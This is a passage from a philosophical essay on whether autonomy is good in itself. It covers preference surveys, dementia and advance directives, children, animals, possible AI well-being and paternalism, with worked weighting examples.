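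This is a sensible way to organise research because it shows when autonomy and happiness rise together, but it doesn't settle whether autonomy is good in itself. Martela and Sheldon count something as a basic need only if satisfying it directly improves how people feel, brings lasting benefits such as better health, explains why other conditions make people feel better, and does all this across cultures. A hedonist could accept all these tests as ways to find important sources of happiness. The "autonomy" that passes them is also a feeling of volition, so the theory doesn't cover someone who gains real control over her life but feels no different. Hedonists and their opponents disagree about whether she is better off.

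### Two ways to find the weights

To combine pleasure and autonomy in one score, we also need to know how much each counts. One method is to ask many people how satisfied they are with their lives, collect other facts about them, and estimate how much each fact contributes to their satisfaction. If one more point of autonomy went with 0.2 more points of satisfaction, and one more point of daily pleasure with 0.4, pleasure would get twice the weight. But this method counts autonomy only for making people more satisfied, so using it means assuming that autonomy isn't good in itself.

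The other method is to ask people to choose between the two goods. In an early example, Matthew Adler and Paul Dolan had 72 undergraduates rank imaginary lives that differed in income, health, happiness and length. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, used a list of 136 aspects of well-being that they compiled from philosophy, psychology and economics. Their main analysis covers 4,608 American adults, whom a survey firm recruited online in December 2011.

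Each screen showed two options that would affect the respondent's life over the next four years. One option might make her health "slightly higher" and the other might make her sense of purpose "much higher", with everything else equal. The options differed in two, three, four or six aspects, which a computer picked at random. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly. By pooling the answers, the researchers could estimate how much each aspect moved people's choices. These are some of the ranks among the 108 aspects that could apply to anyone:

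| Aspect of one's own life | Rank |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 1 |
| Health | 3 |
| Many options, and the freedom to choose among them | 9 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 |
| How much of the time one feels happy | 31 |
| How happy one feels | 39 |

Freedom did even better when respondents voted on policies that would affect the whole nation, coming first among the same 108 aspects. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which appeared only in these votes, scored higher still. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people voting on policy would rather widen others' options than choose outcomes for them. If so, some of these votes may express respect for other people's choices rather than a belief about what benefits them.

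The table doesn't show that a unit of freedom is worth more than a unit of happiness, because "much higher" may mean a bigger change for one than for the other. A larger study, *What Do People Want?* (2025) by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, compares this problem to asking whether watermelons are worth more than grapes, which depends on whether we count by the piece or by the pound. The researchers therefore asked people to rate their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, and then to choose between changes of a few points. Someone who prefers 2 more points of control over her life to 6 more points of happiness values a point of control more than three times as highly as a point of happiness.

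Their main results come from 896 American online workers, who made 574,282 such choices about 126 aspects. Compared with a point of the average aspect, a point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth about 1.6 to 2 times as much, and a point of their children's health was worth 67 times as much to parents. In a presentation of the study, Benjamin and colleagues list the top ten aspects. Nearly all are about the health, happiness or safety of family members, and none is about freedom or control over one's own life, although the survey asked about people's "sense of control".

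For many aspects of well-being, people who had less of one valued an extra point of it more. This supports diminishing returns and means that no single weight for autonomy is likely to suit everyone. A cheerful woman whose husband makes all her decisions may gain more from a little control than a lonely woman who already makes her own.

In another large survey, published in 2017, Adler, Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked people whether they would choose happiness over other goods in life. Benjamin and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people will give up some happiness for other things and often value those things more. That counts against the claim that people want only happiness, though someone who would give up happiness for health may not give it up for autonomy.

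### Does choosing autonomy show that it benefits us?

Parents would give up a lot of their own happiness for a child's health, but that doesn't show the sacrifice makes the parents better off. People choose against their own good in many other cases, as Korva did when she gave up meat. Benjamin and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect preference and well-being to differ little in their surveys. This seems optimistic, given how many of the top aspects are about other people.

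Hersch sets out three conditions that the philosopher Daniel Hausman requires before treating people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. The chooser must have true beliefs about the options, be a good judge of what benefits her, and be aiming at her own good. Survey answers about freedom may not meet one or more of these conditions. Someone who has never had much freedom may not know how stressful it can be, and someone else may choose it because she thinks a free person is more admirable.

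Some evidence suggests that people report the preferences they would like to have. In the 2011 survey, power over others, social status and high relative income ranked lowest, although other research suggests that people care about status a good deal. In the later study, people's reluctance to admit wanting something explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the weights.

A hedonist can also explain freedom's high rank by the fact that having options helps people get almost everything else they want. The researchers told respondents to hold other things equal, but many people ignored similar instructions about the experience machine. Some of the weight respondents gave to freedom therefore probably reflects the happiness, security and health they expect it to bring. The item also combined having options with being free to choose, and left out making good use of either. In the study's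 web appendix (2013), Benjamin and colleagues add that people might want the perception of choice whether or not they have it.

Choices can also mislead because choosing affects how we feel. A man may give a colleague money when she asks, yet wish she had never asked. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, found that standard methods based on choice mismeasure welfare because what people prefer depends on which options they have. They also found that reported happiness and satisfaction don't capture all of welfare, so they combine those reports with evidence from choices.

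Stated preferences are therefore some evidence that autonomy benefits people, but they don't give exact weights. They show that many people still care about having options when asked to set other goods aside. To conclude that having options is good for them in itself, we also have to assume that these people are right about their own good and weren't thinking of what the options would lead to.

### Can policy avoid taking a side?

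Governments that want to improve people's lives face the same difficulty on a larger scale, and may not want to impose one view of the good life on everyone. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed in 2015 that policy should defer to people's "personal welfare values", meaning what they value as part of their own well-being. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. They think people's values are the best evidence available of what benefits them, and that the people a policy is meant to help should be able to see it as justified. They don't claim that a person's values make things good for her.

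Hersch argues that Haybron and Tiberius's proposal can't work without a theory of well-being. They could limit it to things that every major theory favours, such as relieving suffering, but then any of those theories would give the same advice and the proposal would add nothing. If they go further, they need a way to tell which of a person's values concern her own well-being, and a reason to think those values are usually correct. Hersch thinks both require a view about what well-being is.

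He seems right that we can't call people's values reliable evidence without some idea of what they are evidence of. Haybron and Tiberius have a better reply if they rely on respect. A government could defer to citizens' values because the lives are theirs, even if the citizens are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. That would justify deference without a theory of well-being, but it would require a moral position on who should decide, and it wouldn't tell the government how much good its policies do.

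Hersch proposes a compromise as a useful guide for policy, not as the truth about well-being. Hedonists care about experience, desire theorists about what people endorse, and list theorists about what really happens, so he counts only experiences that a person endorses and that match reality. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third prefers team sports, so they settle on volleyball.

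On this account, running your own life benefits you if you actually run it, experience doing so and endorse it. Edna gains nothing from her pride in keeping a plant alive, because she didn't keep it alive. The woman who would gladly let her sister decide everything gains nothing from making her own decisions if she doesn't endorse having to make them. So Hersch accepts a version of the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless she accepts it as good.

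The compromise is less neutral than the volleyball example suggests. Suppose a dying man is comforted by the false belief that his son is on the way. A hedonist will say the comfort does him good, but on Hersch's account it doesn't count as a benefit. On his account, a scientist also doesn't benefit from a cure her work made possible if she never hears of it, though many list theorists would say she does. Hersch requires all three conditions, so he leaves out benefits that each family of theories recognises. This supports his claim that policy can't avoid taking a side.

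### When there is only a rough answer

We may not need exact weights to make some decisions. Benjamin and colleagues designed their index for small changes, where the effect on well-being is roughly:

(weight of pleasure × change in pleasure) + (weight of autonomy × change in autonomy)

The weights shift over a large change, because a person who gains a lot of one good needs it less. The index then gives only a partial ordering, ranking some pairs of lives but not others.

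Something similar happens if we know the weights only roughly. Suppose the evidence shows only that pleasure should get between 50 and 70 per cent of the weight in Nadia's average. Her self-directed life then scores higher than the hill farm at every weight in the range. But the managed life scores higher than the self-directed one once pleasure's weight passes 62.5 per cent, so we can't say which of those two is better for her.

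More research might narrow the range, or there might be no exact weight to find. One test is to imagine that Nadia knows everything relevant about the managed and self-directed lives and still judges neither to be better. If they were exactly equal, adding one enjoyable evening a year to the managed life would make it the better one. If she still can't rank them then, and she isn't overlooking anything, the two lives are probably only roughly comparable. Her friends could still advise her against the farm, but they couldn't find out by further measurement which of the other two lives was better for her.

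## People and animals with little or no autonomy

A newborn baby has no plans for her life, so she can't succeed or fail at carrying them out. If autonomy is part of well-being, then babies, people with advanced dementia and animals might all seem badly off, however happy they are.

Suppose we give a contented baby 8 out of 10 for pleasure and 0 for autonomy. Multiplying the two can't be the right way to measure her well-being, because the result is 0 and would stay 0 even if curing her colic made her happier. Averaging them gives her 4, and curing her colic would raise that, but she could never score more than 5. This limit is easier to accept, since perhaps no baby is as well off as a flourishing adult.

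A baby's low score for autonomy doesn't mean that anything has harmed her, because babies can't run their own lives anyway. But Alzheimer's disease takes autonomy away from people who had it. So someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself can call the disease a misfortune without calling infancy one.

### One theory or several

Lin, who proposed the comparison between Anna and Bea, argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that has any. He denies that humans, bats and fish each need their own theory because they differ so much. A hedonist, for example, can say that only pleasure is good for a bat or a bishop, even though they enjoy very different things. A pluralist can likewise apply one list of goods, pleasure and autonomy, to both, and add that a bat can have only pleasure.

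A theory then has to give sensible answers about everyone, and Lin accepts that many existing theories don't. Sumner's theory seems to be one of them, because a newborn can't judge that her life is going well. Badhwar's is another. She requires people to find their lives meaningful, and Skelton (2018) objects in *Children and well-being* that children don't have the concept of a meaningful life. Aristotle accepted that children can't fare well, and thought that people who call a boy happy are really congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies that we can think a sick child is doing badly now while expecting her to recover and have a wonderful future.

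Skelton thinks that children need a separate theory of well-being. On his view, a child's well-being consists in being happy in valuable relationships, intellectual activity and play. He explains in Western News' *Tiny happy people faring well* (2015) that happiness isn't enough because a child might be happy doing something mindless, and her point of view is too immature to determine what is good for her.

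Surprisingly, this theory implies that a toddler's joy at the warmth of the sun on her face does her no good in itself, because it isn't joy in a relationship, a game or anything intellectual. Having a stimulating teacher also does her no good in itself if she doesn't enjoy the teacher's company. Skelton considers giving a little value to enjoyment alone, and to relationships and activities the child doesn't enjoy, but recognises that his theory would then be hard to distinguish from an objective list.

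Having separate theories for children and adults also makes it hard to explain growing up. If the theory for adults counts every pleasure as a benefit, an hour enjoying the sun can be good for a woman of twenty-five even though the same pleasure did her no good when she was five. Richard Kraut avoids this problem with one theory for all human beings. He holds that we flourish by enjoying the development and use of the powers we have at our age. But he denies that pleasure is good for us when it doesn't involve developing or using those powers.

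Another option is to divide beings by their abilities instead of their age. Those capable of autonomy would have an extra part to their well-being as persons. This would explain why Nadia loses something when her parents run her life, while a cat loses nothing when its owner chooses its food. But if a man's dementia becomes so severe that he is no longer capable of autonomy, this part no longer applies to him. We then can't say that he is worse off for lacking autonomy, although losing it seems to be one of the worst effects of the disease.

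A single list that includes both pleasure and autonomy handles these cases better. On this view, the toddler benefits from the sun and can benefit in more ways as she grows up, and the man with dementia has lost a good he used to have. But anyone who holds this view must accept that even the happiest baby may be worse off than an adult with ordinary worries.

### Is childhood bad for children?

Some philosophers think children's lack of autonomy is bad in itself. Skelton discusses Sarah Hannan's argument that childhood is, on balance, bad for children because they are poor at working out how to get what they want, have no settled values, live under other people's control and can't meet their own basic needs.

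Skelton asks us to imagine a boy playing in the sun with a close friend while his parents watch over them. The boys invented the game, and they stop now and then to discuss how the Easter Bunny manages his deliveries. Someone else decides when the boy eats, washes and goes to bed, but it is hard to believe that his life is bad for him. Skelton thinks the evils Hannan describes are obstacles to well-being or causes of harm, like a badly run government, and not bad in themselves.

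Hannan replies that even a fortunate child isn't secure, because things could easily have gone wrong and he could have done nothing about it. Skelton answers that this gives us a reason to protect him, but that being at risk isn't obviously bad for him in itself. He admits that Hannan's view is more plausible for infants, who cry a lot and depend on others for everything. But an infant's colic is surely bad for her because it hurts, not because she lacks settled values. The boy's case therefore supports Mathison's tentative conclusion that a lack of autonomy is only the absence of a good.

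Children also raise the question of whether a life can go well as a whole for someone who can't think about it as a whole. In *Children's Prudential Value*, Skelton discusses David Velleman's claim that a cow can fare well or badly only at particular moments, because it can't think of itself as existing over time. The same would seem to be true of young children. Skelton finds this hard to accept, since a child forced to be a soldier seems to have a bad life, not just a series of bad moments. The question matters even more for people who could once think about their whole lives and no longer can.

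### Margo's earlier refusal

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo. She painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in no particular order, and he thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo had signed instructions (an advance directive) refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, would it be good for her to have them?

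Dworkin's answer depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in what we value becoming a reality, whether or not we experience it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and Dworkin thinks we can preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies.

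Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs Dworkin's argument about patients like Margo. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Margo's directive expresses a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia.
2. Her illness has left her able to form only experiential interests.
3. Critical interests matter more to a person's well-being than experiential ones.
4. Satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who no longer understands it.
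5. So it is best for Margo if nobody treats her pneumonia.

Dworkin thinks critical interests matter more because we want our lives to make sense as a whole. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the quality of everything before it.

Dworkin (1986) also has an argument that bears on what we owe Margo, as opposed to what would benefit her. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he holds that the right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values, even against their own interests. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in advance but demands one after an accident leaves him deranged. Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy if he would later recover and be appalled. He infers that a right to autonomy can require us to deny treatment to a patient with dementia who pleads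 for it, though he allows that we may have other good reasons to provide it.

### Do Margo's old values still count?

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision about Margo's care can affect only her present and future. Dresser thinks a patient's interests depend on what the patient can now experience or care about, so serving interests the patient has lost is pointless. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concludes that we should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how bad an illness will be, and that many patients adapt to a life they once dreaded.

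The point about bad predictions doesn't cover every case. Hawkins describes Rupina, who knew when she signed her directive that people with dementia can be happy, but didn't want her life to end that way. In such a case, Dresser has to rely on her claim that interests a person has lost no longer count, which Dworkin rejects because of cases like the sailor's boat. A hedonist will side with Dresser, since a death that Margo doesn't want can't make her past any more pleasant.

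In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that critical interests matter but denies that patients like Margo have stopped forming them. She also disputes Dworkin's claim that these patients have lost the capacity for autonomy. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Her carers can work that out for her. If Margo still values her painting or her family, those values should guide her care, and they give her a reason to go on living.

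Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) reports that Jaworska first required patients to be able to say something about why a thing is worthwhile, and to recognise that they could be wrong about it. She later required only that they care about something in a sustained way. Once a patient can't do even that, her earlier values again become a guide to what is good for her. But Jaworska also argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even then the interest in staying alive should usually take priority, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

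Hawkins thinks past desires never count towards what is good for someone now. She gives the example of Fariya, who spent years longing to publish her poetry and then became an ambitious literary critic. Fariya no longer cares about the poems, and other critics would take her less seriously if they appeared. A friend who had them published would harm her, however much she once wanted it.

But Fariya changed her mind, whereas Margo may have lost the ability to understand what she used to think. Franklin-Hall bases his own theory on this difference. He thinks a value you no longer hold stops counting if you can still reflect on it, because you are then answerable for having given it up. If you can no longer understand an old value because of dementia, you haven't revised it, so it still counts alongside what you care about now.

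He applies the theory to everyday care. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's, is fairly content in a care home, but he walks around half undressed and has little privacy in his room. He doesn't seem to mind, although he used to think privacy was essential to a dignified life. Here is what each view implies about the two cases if we consider only what is good for the patient.

| View | Margo's pneumonia | Mr Amato's privacy |
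|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Don't treat her | Restore it, if he can no longer judge his life as a whole |
| Dresser | Treat her, because she enjoys her life | It does him no good unless he can still care about it |
| Jaworska | Treat her, especially if she still values things | Go by what he values now, if he values anything |
| Hawkins | Treat her | His old values don't count |
| Franklin-Hall | Her old refusal counts, but so do her present interests | It still matters, if he can't understand why he once valued it |

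Franklin-Hall raises a good objection to Jaworska. Suppose Ms Bell always wanted to keep the family heirlooms in the family. At eighty-five, with dementia, she has forgotten this and loves giving them away to neighbours. If by eighty-eight she can no longer care about anything, Jaworska's theory implies that keeping the heirlooms in the family was good for her, then wasn't, then was again. The more natural view is that the old value counted either throughout her illness or not at all. Franklin-Hall thinks it counted throughout, but it is still hard to say what Mr Amato gains from privacy he doesn't miss.

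Someone who thinks the successful exercise of autonomy is good in itself has some reason to agree with Dworkin. Margo set herself an aim and signed the directive to achieve it. If her carers follow it, she has partly shaped the end of her own life. But on Raibley's 2013 theory, this wouldn't benefit her, because she wouldn't know that she had succeeded. Even if it does benefit her a little, I think that benefit probably doesn't outweigh the years of painting and good company she would lose, and any fear she feels as she dies.

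Hawkins points out that many people with dementia are frightened or distressed rather than happy, and for them the answer may be different. She also leaves open whether to respect Margo's earlier choice even if treatment would be better for her.

Margo can still make small choices, such as which colour to paint with. Seana Shiffrin thinks that controlling one's experience in this way is an important part of autonomy and deserves protection even in people who can no longer direct their lives. Making such choices doesn't require considered values, so many animals can do it too.

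### Animals that make choices

Delon (2022), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, argues that part of what makes an animal's life good is having control over what it does. He grants that animals don't reflect on their values. But people also do many things without reflecting, and we value our freedom to do them. Delon sees no reason to deny that this unreflective control is good for animals if it is good for us. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, reports a similar view from Natalie Thomas, who counts certain freedoms as part of animals' well-being.

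Delon supports his argument with research suggesting that animals want to manage and explore their surroundings, as well as be safe and fed. They will often give up some pleasure for more control. A sow with food and a warm, dry bed may still repeat the same pointless movements, which Peter Singer interprets as trying to make up for having nothing to do.

A hedonist can explain most of this by saying that animals enjoy being active and suffer when they are bored. To test Delon's view, we would have to imagine two equally contented sows, one searching for food in a wood and the other kept content by a drug in a bare pen. Many people would still choose the wood for the sow's sake, but they may be picturing a sow without the drug, who would hate the pen.

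Letting animals choose can also expose them to dangers they don't understand. A cat that slips out at night may choose to cross the road without choosing the risk of being hit, because it doesn't know what a car can do. Keeping it indoors protects it but takes away much of its control. An enclosed garden may give it more control than staying indoors and more safety than roaming freely.

Similarly, Delon argues that leaving wild animals alone doesn't always leave them freer, because hunger, injury and predators also restrict their freedom. He quotes Dale Jamieson's remark that some people may see merit in "protective custody" for animals, since we don't let nature take its course among humans. Delon thinks we should judge both interfering and not interfering partly by how much control the animals end up with, but he allows that a large enough benefit of another kind could justify some loss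 of freedom.

### Autonomy without feeling

If autonomy is good in itself, it might benefit even a being that feels nothing. Wilcox would say that no autonomous being could lack feeling, because he thinks that all agents, and only agents, can feel. Mogensen (2025) disagrees in *Once More, Without Feeling*. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing, usually judges well, understands her options and acts on her conclusions, and nobody has manipulated her. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and nothing in the description requires her to have emotions, moods, pleasures or pains.

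One might object that a being without feelings would have no reason to do anything. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good in it. His disposition may cause his behaviour, but it doesn't make the behaviour sensible. Mogensen answers that feelings could make it sensible, but so could a belief that turning on radios does some good. Artemis can have such beliefs.

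Mogensen nevertheless denies that anything can be good or bad for Artemis. He argues that something can't benefit a person who feels nothing about it, and Artemis feels nothing about anything. He gives the example of Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but becomes glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about his own good. Artemis could still have moral standing, because we can owe her respect for her decisions even if we can't make her better or worse off.

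In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems might have well-being even if they aren't conscious. They discuss agents that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited all the residents and asked what they would like to do there. On many theories of desire, an agent wants something if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring that thing about. If this agent wanted the party, and getting what you want is good for you, then a successful party was good for the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved that it has well-being, but they think the possibility is serious enough to change how we treat such systems.

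The disagreement is partly about what counts as wanting something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure, and infer that desires don't require feelings. Mogensen can accept that such desires exist, but he doesn't think fulfilling them benefits anyone. When people do what they think they ought to and feel nothing good about it, they often seem to be acting against their own interests, as Korva did when she gave up meat. So even if the agent wanted its party, it may not have benefited from having it.

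Artemis is a harder case for Hooker, who thinks that each good on his list can benefit a person who has none of the others. If that is true of autonomy even in a being without feelings, Artemis benefits from running her own life. People who find this hard to believe can say that autonomy benefits only beings who can feel. They can still hold that Hana is better off in the life she chose, because she has feelings.

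Mogensen's own requirement is stricter than a capacity for feeling, because he thinks every benefit must involve some feeling in the person who receives it. On that view, if the woman who would gladly let her sister make all her decisions feels nothing about making them herself, then making them is not in itself a benefit to her. Artemis's case doesn't help us choose between the two requirements, because she meets neither.

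## When helping someone means overriding their choice

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Other people have to make decisions for a baby, but a competent adult can make his own, so a helper who thinks he is choosing badly has to decide whether to interfere. Whether interfering benefits him depends on what his well-being consists of.

Paul is a healthy man of sixty who lives alone. Here are four things that people might do for his sake:

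- Paul plans to sail alone across the North Sea in January, and the harbour master forbids it.
- Paul's brother dies in great pain, and a nurse tells Paul that he died peacefully.
- Paul's employer enrols him in a pension scheme, which he can leave by filling in a short form.
- Paul's sister gives him £200 for his birthday instead of choosing a coat for him.

The pension scheme is an example of a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people towards one without removing the others or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose.

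| Act | Hedonism | Adding pleasure and autonomy | Counting only what Paul accepts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding the voyage | Benefits him if it prevents more suffering than the pleasure it costs him | Benefits him only if the other gains outweigh his loss of control | No benefit unless he comes to accept that staying ashore was good |
| The nurse's lie | Benefits him if he never finds out | Benefits him, unless he needed the truth to make a decision | No benefit if he would reject comfort that rests on a lie |
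| Enrolling him in the pension | Benefits him if he will enjoy the money more later than now | A small loss of control now, perhaps a gain when his savings give him more options | A benefit if he values having savings |
| Giving cash instead of a coat | Better if he buys something he enjoys more than the coat | Better in one further way, because he chooses for himself | Better if he values what he buys more than the coat |

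A hedonist has no objection in principle to forbidding, lying or nudging, but people usually know better than officials what they enjoy. Pope lists this among the four strongest standard objections to hard paternalism, which overrides even informed, voluntary choices. But Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that considerations of usefulness can establish only a presumption against interfering. If Paul has never sailed in winter and the harbour master has spent thirty years rescuing people who tried it, the harbour master may be the better judge of how much Paul would enjoy the trip.

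The lie raises a problem for the view that only what Paul accepts can benefit him. He gladly accepts the comfort, but only because he believes the nurse. If his present acceptance is enough, every successful lie of this kind counts as a benefit. If we ask instead what he would accept if he knew the truth, the answer depends on how much he cares about knowing it. If well-being is the sum of pleasure and autonomy, Paul loses little from the lie if he had nothing to decide, but more if he would have complained to the hospital.

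Defaults like the one in Paul's pension scheme can have large effects. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86 per cent of new employees at an American company took part in its pension plan when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49 per cent of those hired the year before. Many of the extra members had probably never thought about whether to join. Their saving is therefore a poor example of self-direction, but so is not saving because one never got round to joining. Since the employer has to choose some default, a nudge may reduce autonomy very little.

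How much the cash adds to Paul's autonomy depends on how much control he already has over what he buys. Another £200 hardly gives him more say over his life if he earns a good salary, but it could make a real difference if he has to ask his relatives for every purchase.

### Weighing a ban

Suppose the voyage was at the centre of Paul's plans for the year. The ban spares him a cold and frightening crossing, so it raises his pleasure from 5 to 7 out of 10, even after we allow for his annoyance. It lowers his autonomy from 7 to 4. If pleasure has a weight of w and autonomy has the rest, his well-being without the ban is:

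5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

With the ban, it is:

7w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 3w

The ban benefits him when:

4 + 3w > 7 − 2w
5w > 3
w > 0.6

With equal weights, the ban lowers Paul's score from 6 to 5.5. If pleasure gets 70 per cent of the weight, the ban raises it from 5.6 to 6.1. A hedonist, who gives pleasure all the weight, sees only a rise from 5 to 7. If we know only that pleasure deserves between 50 and 70 per cent, we can't say whether the harbour master has helped Paul or harmed him.

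The loss of autonomy is also more certain than the gain in pleasure. If there is an even chance that the crossing would have gone well, in which case the ban adds nothing to Paul's pleasure, the expected gain is only 1 point. The ban then has an expected benefit only if pleasure has more than 75 per cent of the weight.

Counting autonomy as a benefit therefore makes paternalism harder to justify, but it doesn't rule it out. If the crossing would have been so terrible that the ban raises Paul's pleasure from 1 to 7, pleasure needs only a third of the weight for the ban to benefit him. To rule out paternalism, we would have to say that no amount of pleasure or relief can make up for any loss of autonomy. It would then be bad for a man if someone briefly held him back from an electric fence he had decided to touch, even if the shock would have left him in agony for years.

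### Interfering to protect later choices

Counting autonomy as a benefit can even be a reason to interfere with someone's choice. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society may restrict adults' freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. But he thinks the law is right to treat a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery as void, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it.

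Suppose a man wants to sell himself into slavery for twenty years, and we score his autonomy each year. If we let him, he scores 7 this year, while he arranges the sale, and 0 in each of the other nineteen, for a total of 7. If we stop him, he scores only 4 this year but 7 in each of the others, for a total of 4 + (19 × 7), or 137. Anyone who thinks autonomy is good in itself should conclude that stopping him benefits him, even if he would be equally happy either way. A hedonist has no such reason to stop a man who would be content as a slave, though she may doubt that many people would be.

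Gerald Dworkin concludes from Mill's example that even someone who values free choice for its own sake has to allow some paternalism, because interfering with a person now may preserve a wider range of freedom for that person later.

It is hard to say where such interference should stop. A novice who takes a lifelong vow of obedience also gives up many later choices. So does the woman who would gladly let her sister make all her decisions, at least if Wall is right that a life under someone else's direction isn't autonomous just because the person chose it. A sum like the one above could favour stopping both of them. A theory that counts autonomy as a benefit can therefore be more intrusive than hedonism, which would give no reason to stop them as long as they were happy.

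Mill's example of a slavery contract suggests that the law can protect a person's later autonomy while interfering very little with his original choice. A court that refuses to enforce the contract doesn't prevent the man from obeying his master for twenty years. It only refuses to hold him to the bargain if he changes his mind. Similarly, the law can let people take religious vows and also let them leave. This approach doesn't help when the choice is irreversible, as when someone wants to take a drug that will destroy his ability to reason.

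### Must people accept what benefits them?

The endorsement constraint, which Hersch built into his compromise, seems to provide a stronger objection to overriding people's choices. Kymlicka argues that if nothing improves a person's life unless he accepts it as good, a policy that overrides people's beliefs about value in order to improve their lives defeats itself. On this view, keeping Paul ashore doesn't benefit him unless he values being there, and the harbour master can't make him value it.

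Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo's advance directive, gives a deeper reason for the constraint. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, explains that for Dworkin a good life is a good response to a challenge. The performance counts, not just the result, and the motives behind it affect how good it is. So a person gains nothing from excelling at activities he doesn't believe in. But believing in an activity isn't enough to make it good for him. Playing the piano well might improve the life of someone who values it, but lying on the sofa might not, even for someone who values that.

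Clayton separates two ideas in Dworkin's view. The first is that people must identify with the lives they lead, and the second is that they must work out for themselves what makes their lives valuable. A child whose parents force her to take piano lessons may later agree that the lessons improved her life. She then identifies with that part of her life, although she didn't choose it.

The piano lessons are a problem for anyone who wants to use the endorsement constraint against paternalism. If later acceptance is enough, the harbour master can hope that Paul will endorse the ban by spring. But if any kind of later acceptance is enough, we could benefit people by brainwashing them until they approved of what we had done. Dworkin therefore excludes acceptance that we produce by weakening a person's ability to reflect. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the ban improved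 Paul's life if he is grateful at sixty-one, resentful at sixty-five and grateful again at seventy, since each opinion may be reflective and they can't all be right.

Thomas Hurka raises other objections in an exchange with Kymlicka, which Sládeček (2021), *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, discusses. Hurka distinguishes a strong version of the constraint, on which an activity has no value for a person who doesn't endorse it, from a weak version, on which endorsing it adds to its value. He finds the strong version absurd. Sládeček illustrates the point with Franz Kafka, who was dissatisfied with his own extraordinary works. The example shows that a work can be good even if its author thinks otherwise. It doesn't settle whether writing those works was good for Kafka, though people who count achievement as a benefit will probably say it was.

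The weak version is easier to believe, but it allows a good deal of paternalism. Suppose endorsing an activity doubles its value. Studying philosophy is worth 4 to a man who sees no point in it and 8 to one who does, while watching bad television is worth 1 without endorsement and 2 with it. A man who loves bad television and sees no point in philosophy is then better off if we force him to study (4) than if we let him watch (2).

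Hurka also points out that a ban need not force anyone into a particular activity. If Paul could spend the winter in ten ways, ranked from best to worst, and we forbade only the worst, he could still choose freely among the other nine and wholeheartedly endorse his choice. If he can't cross the North Sea in January, for example, he may decide to sail round the Baltic in June and value that trip. So even the strong version doesn't show that the ban fails to benefit him.

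Sládeček replies that people cannot legitimately claim truly evil activities, such as making others suffer, as options, so forbidding them is no problem for Kymlicka. Banning a merely worthless activity still takes pleasure away from the people who like it. These replies don't cover Paul's voyage, which is dangerous but neither evil nor worthless. To object to the ban, Dworkin has to rely on the idea that people must work out for themselves how to live. But that makes self-direction part of a good life, and if it is one part among others, a large enough gain in the others can outweigh it.

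Arneson raises a further difficulty, which Sládeček also discusses. People can value an activity without making it one of their aims. A man may sincerely think learning a language is more worthwhile than drinking beer on the sofa, and still choose the sofa every evening. If his family forces him to attend a language class, he gets something he already accepts as good, so the endorsement constraint gives no grounds for objecting.

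Sládeček answers that a man can value hard-won achievements without approving of strong interference with his leisure. He also thinks it matters who interferes. A man might let his wife turn off the television so that he gets on with his reading, but he wouldn't let the police do it. That is surely right, but if he reads the same book with the same interest either way, it is hard to see how the evening could be good for him in one case and bad in the other. The objection to the policeman seems to be about police authority, not the man's well-being.

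### Choosing a concert for someone else

Giving somebody a present requires a view about what is good for her, even though it doesn't override her choice. In another version of his concert example, Heathwood imagines taking a niece out for her birthday. She would love every minute of a concert by the rapper Tokyo Jetz, and would enjoy the cellist Yo-Yo Ma less. Everything else being equal, he thinks Tokyo Jetz would give her the better night.

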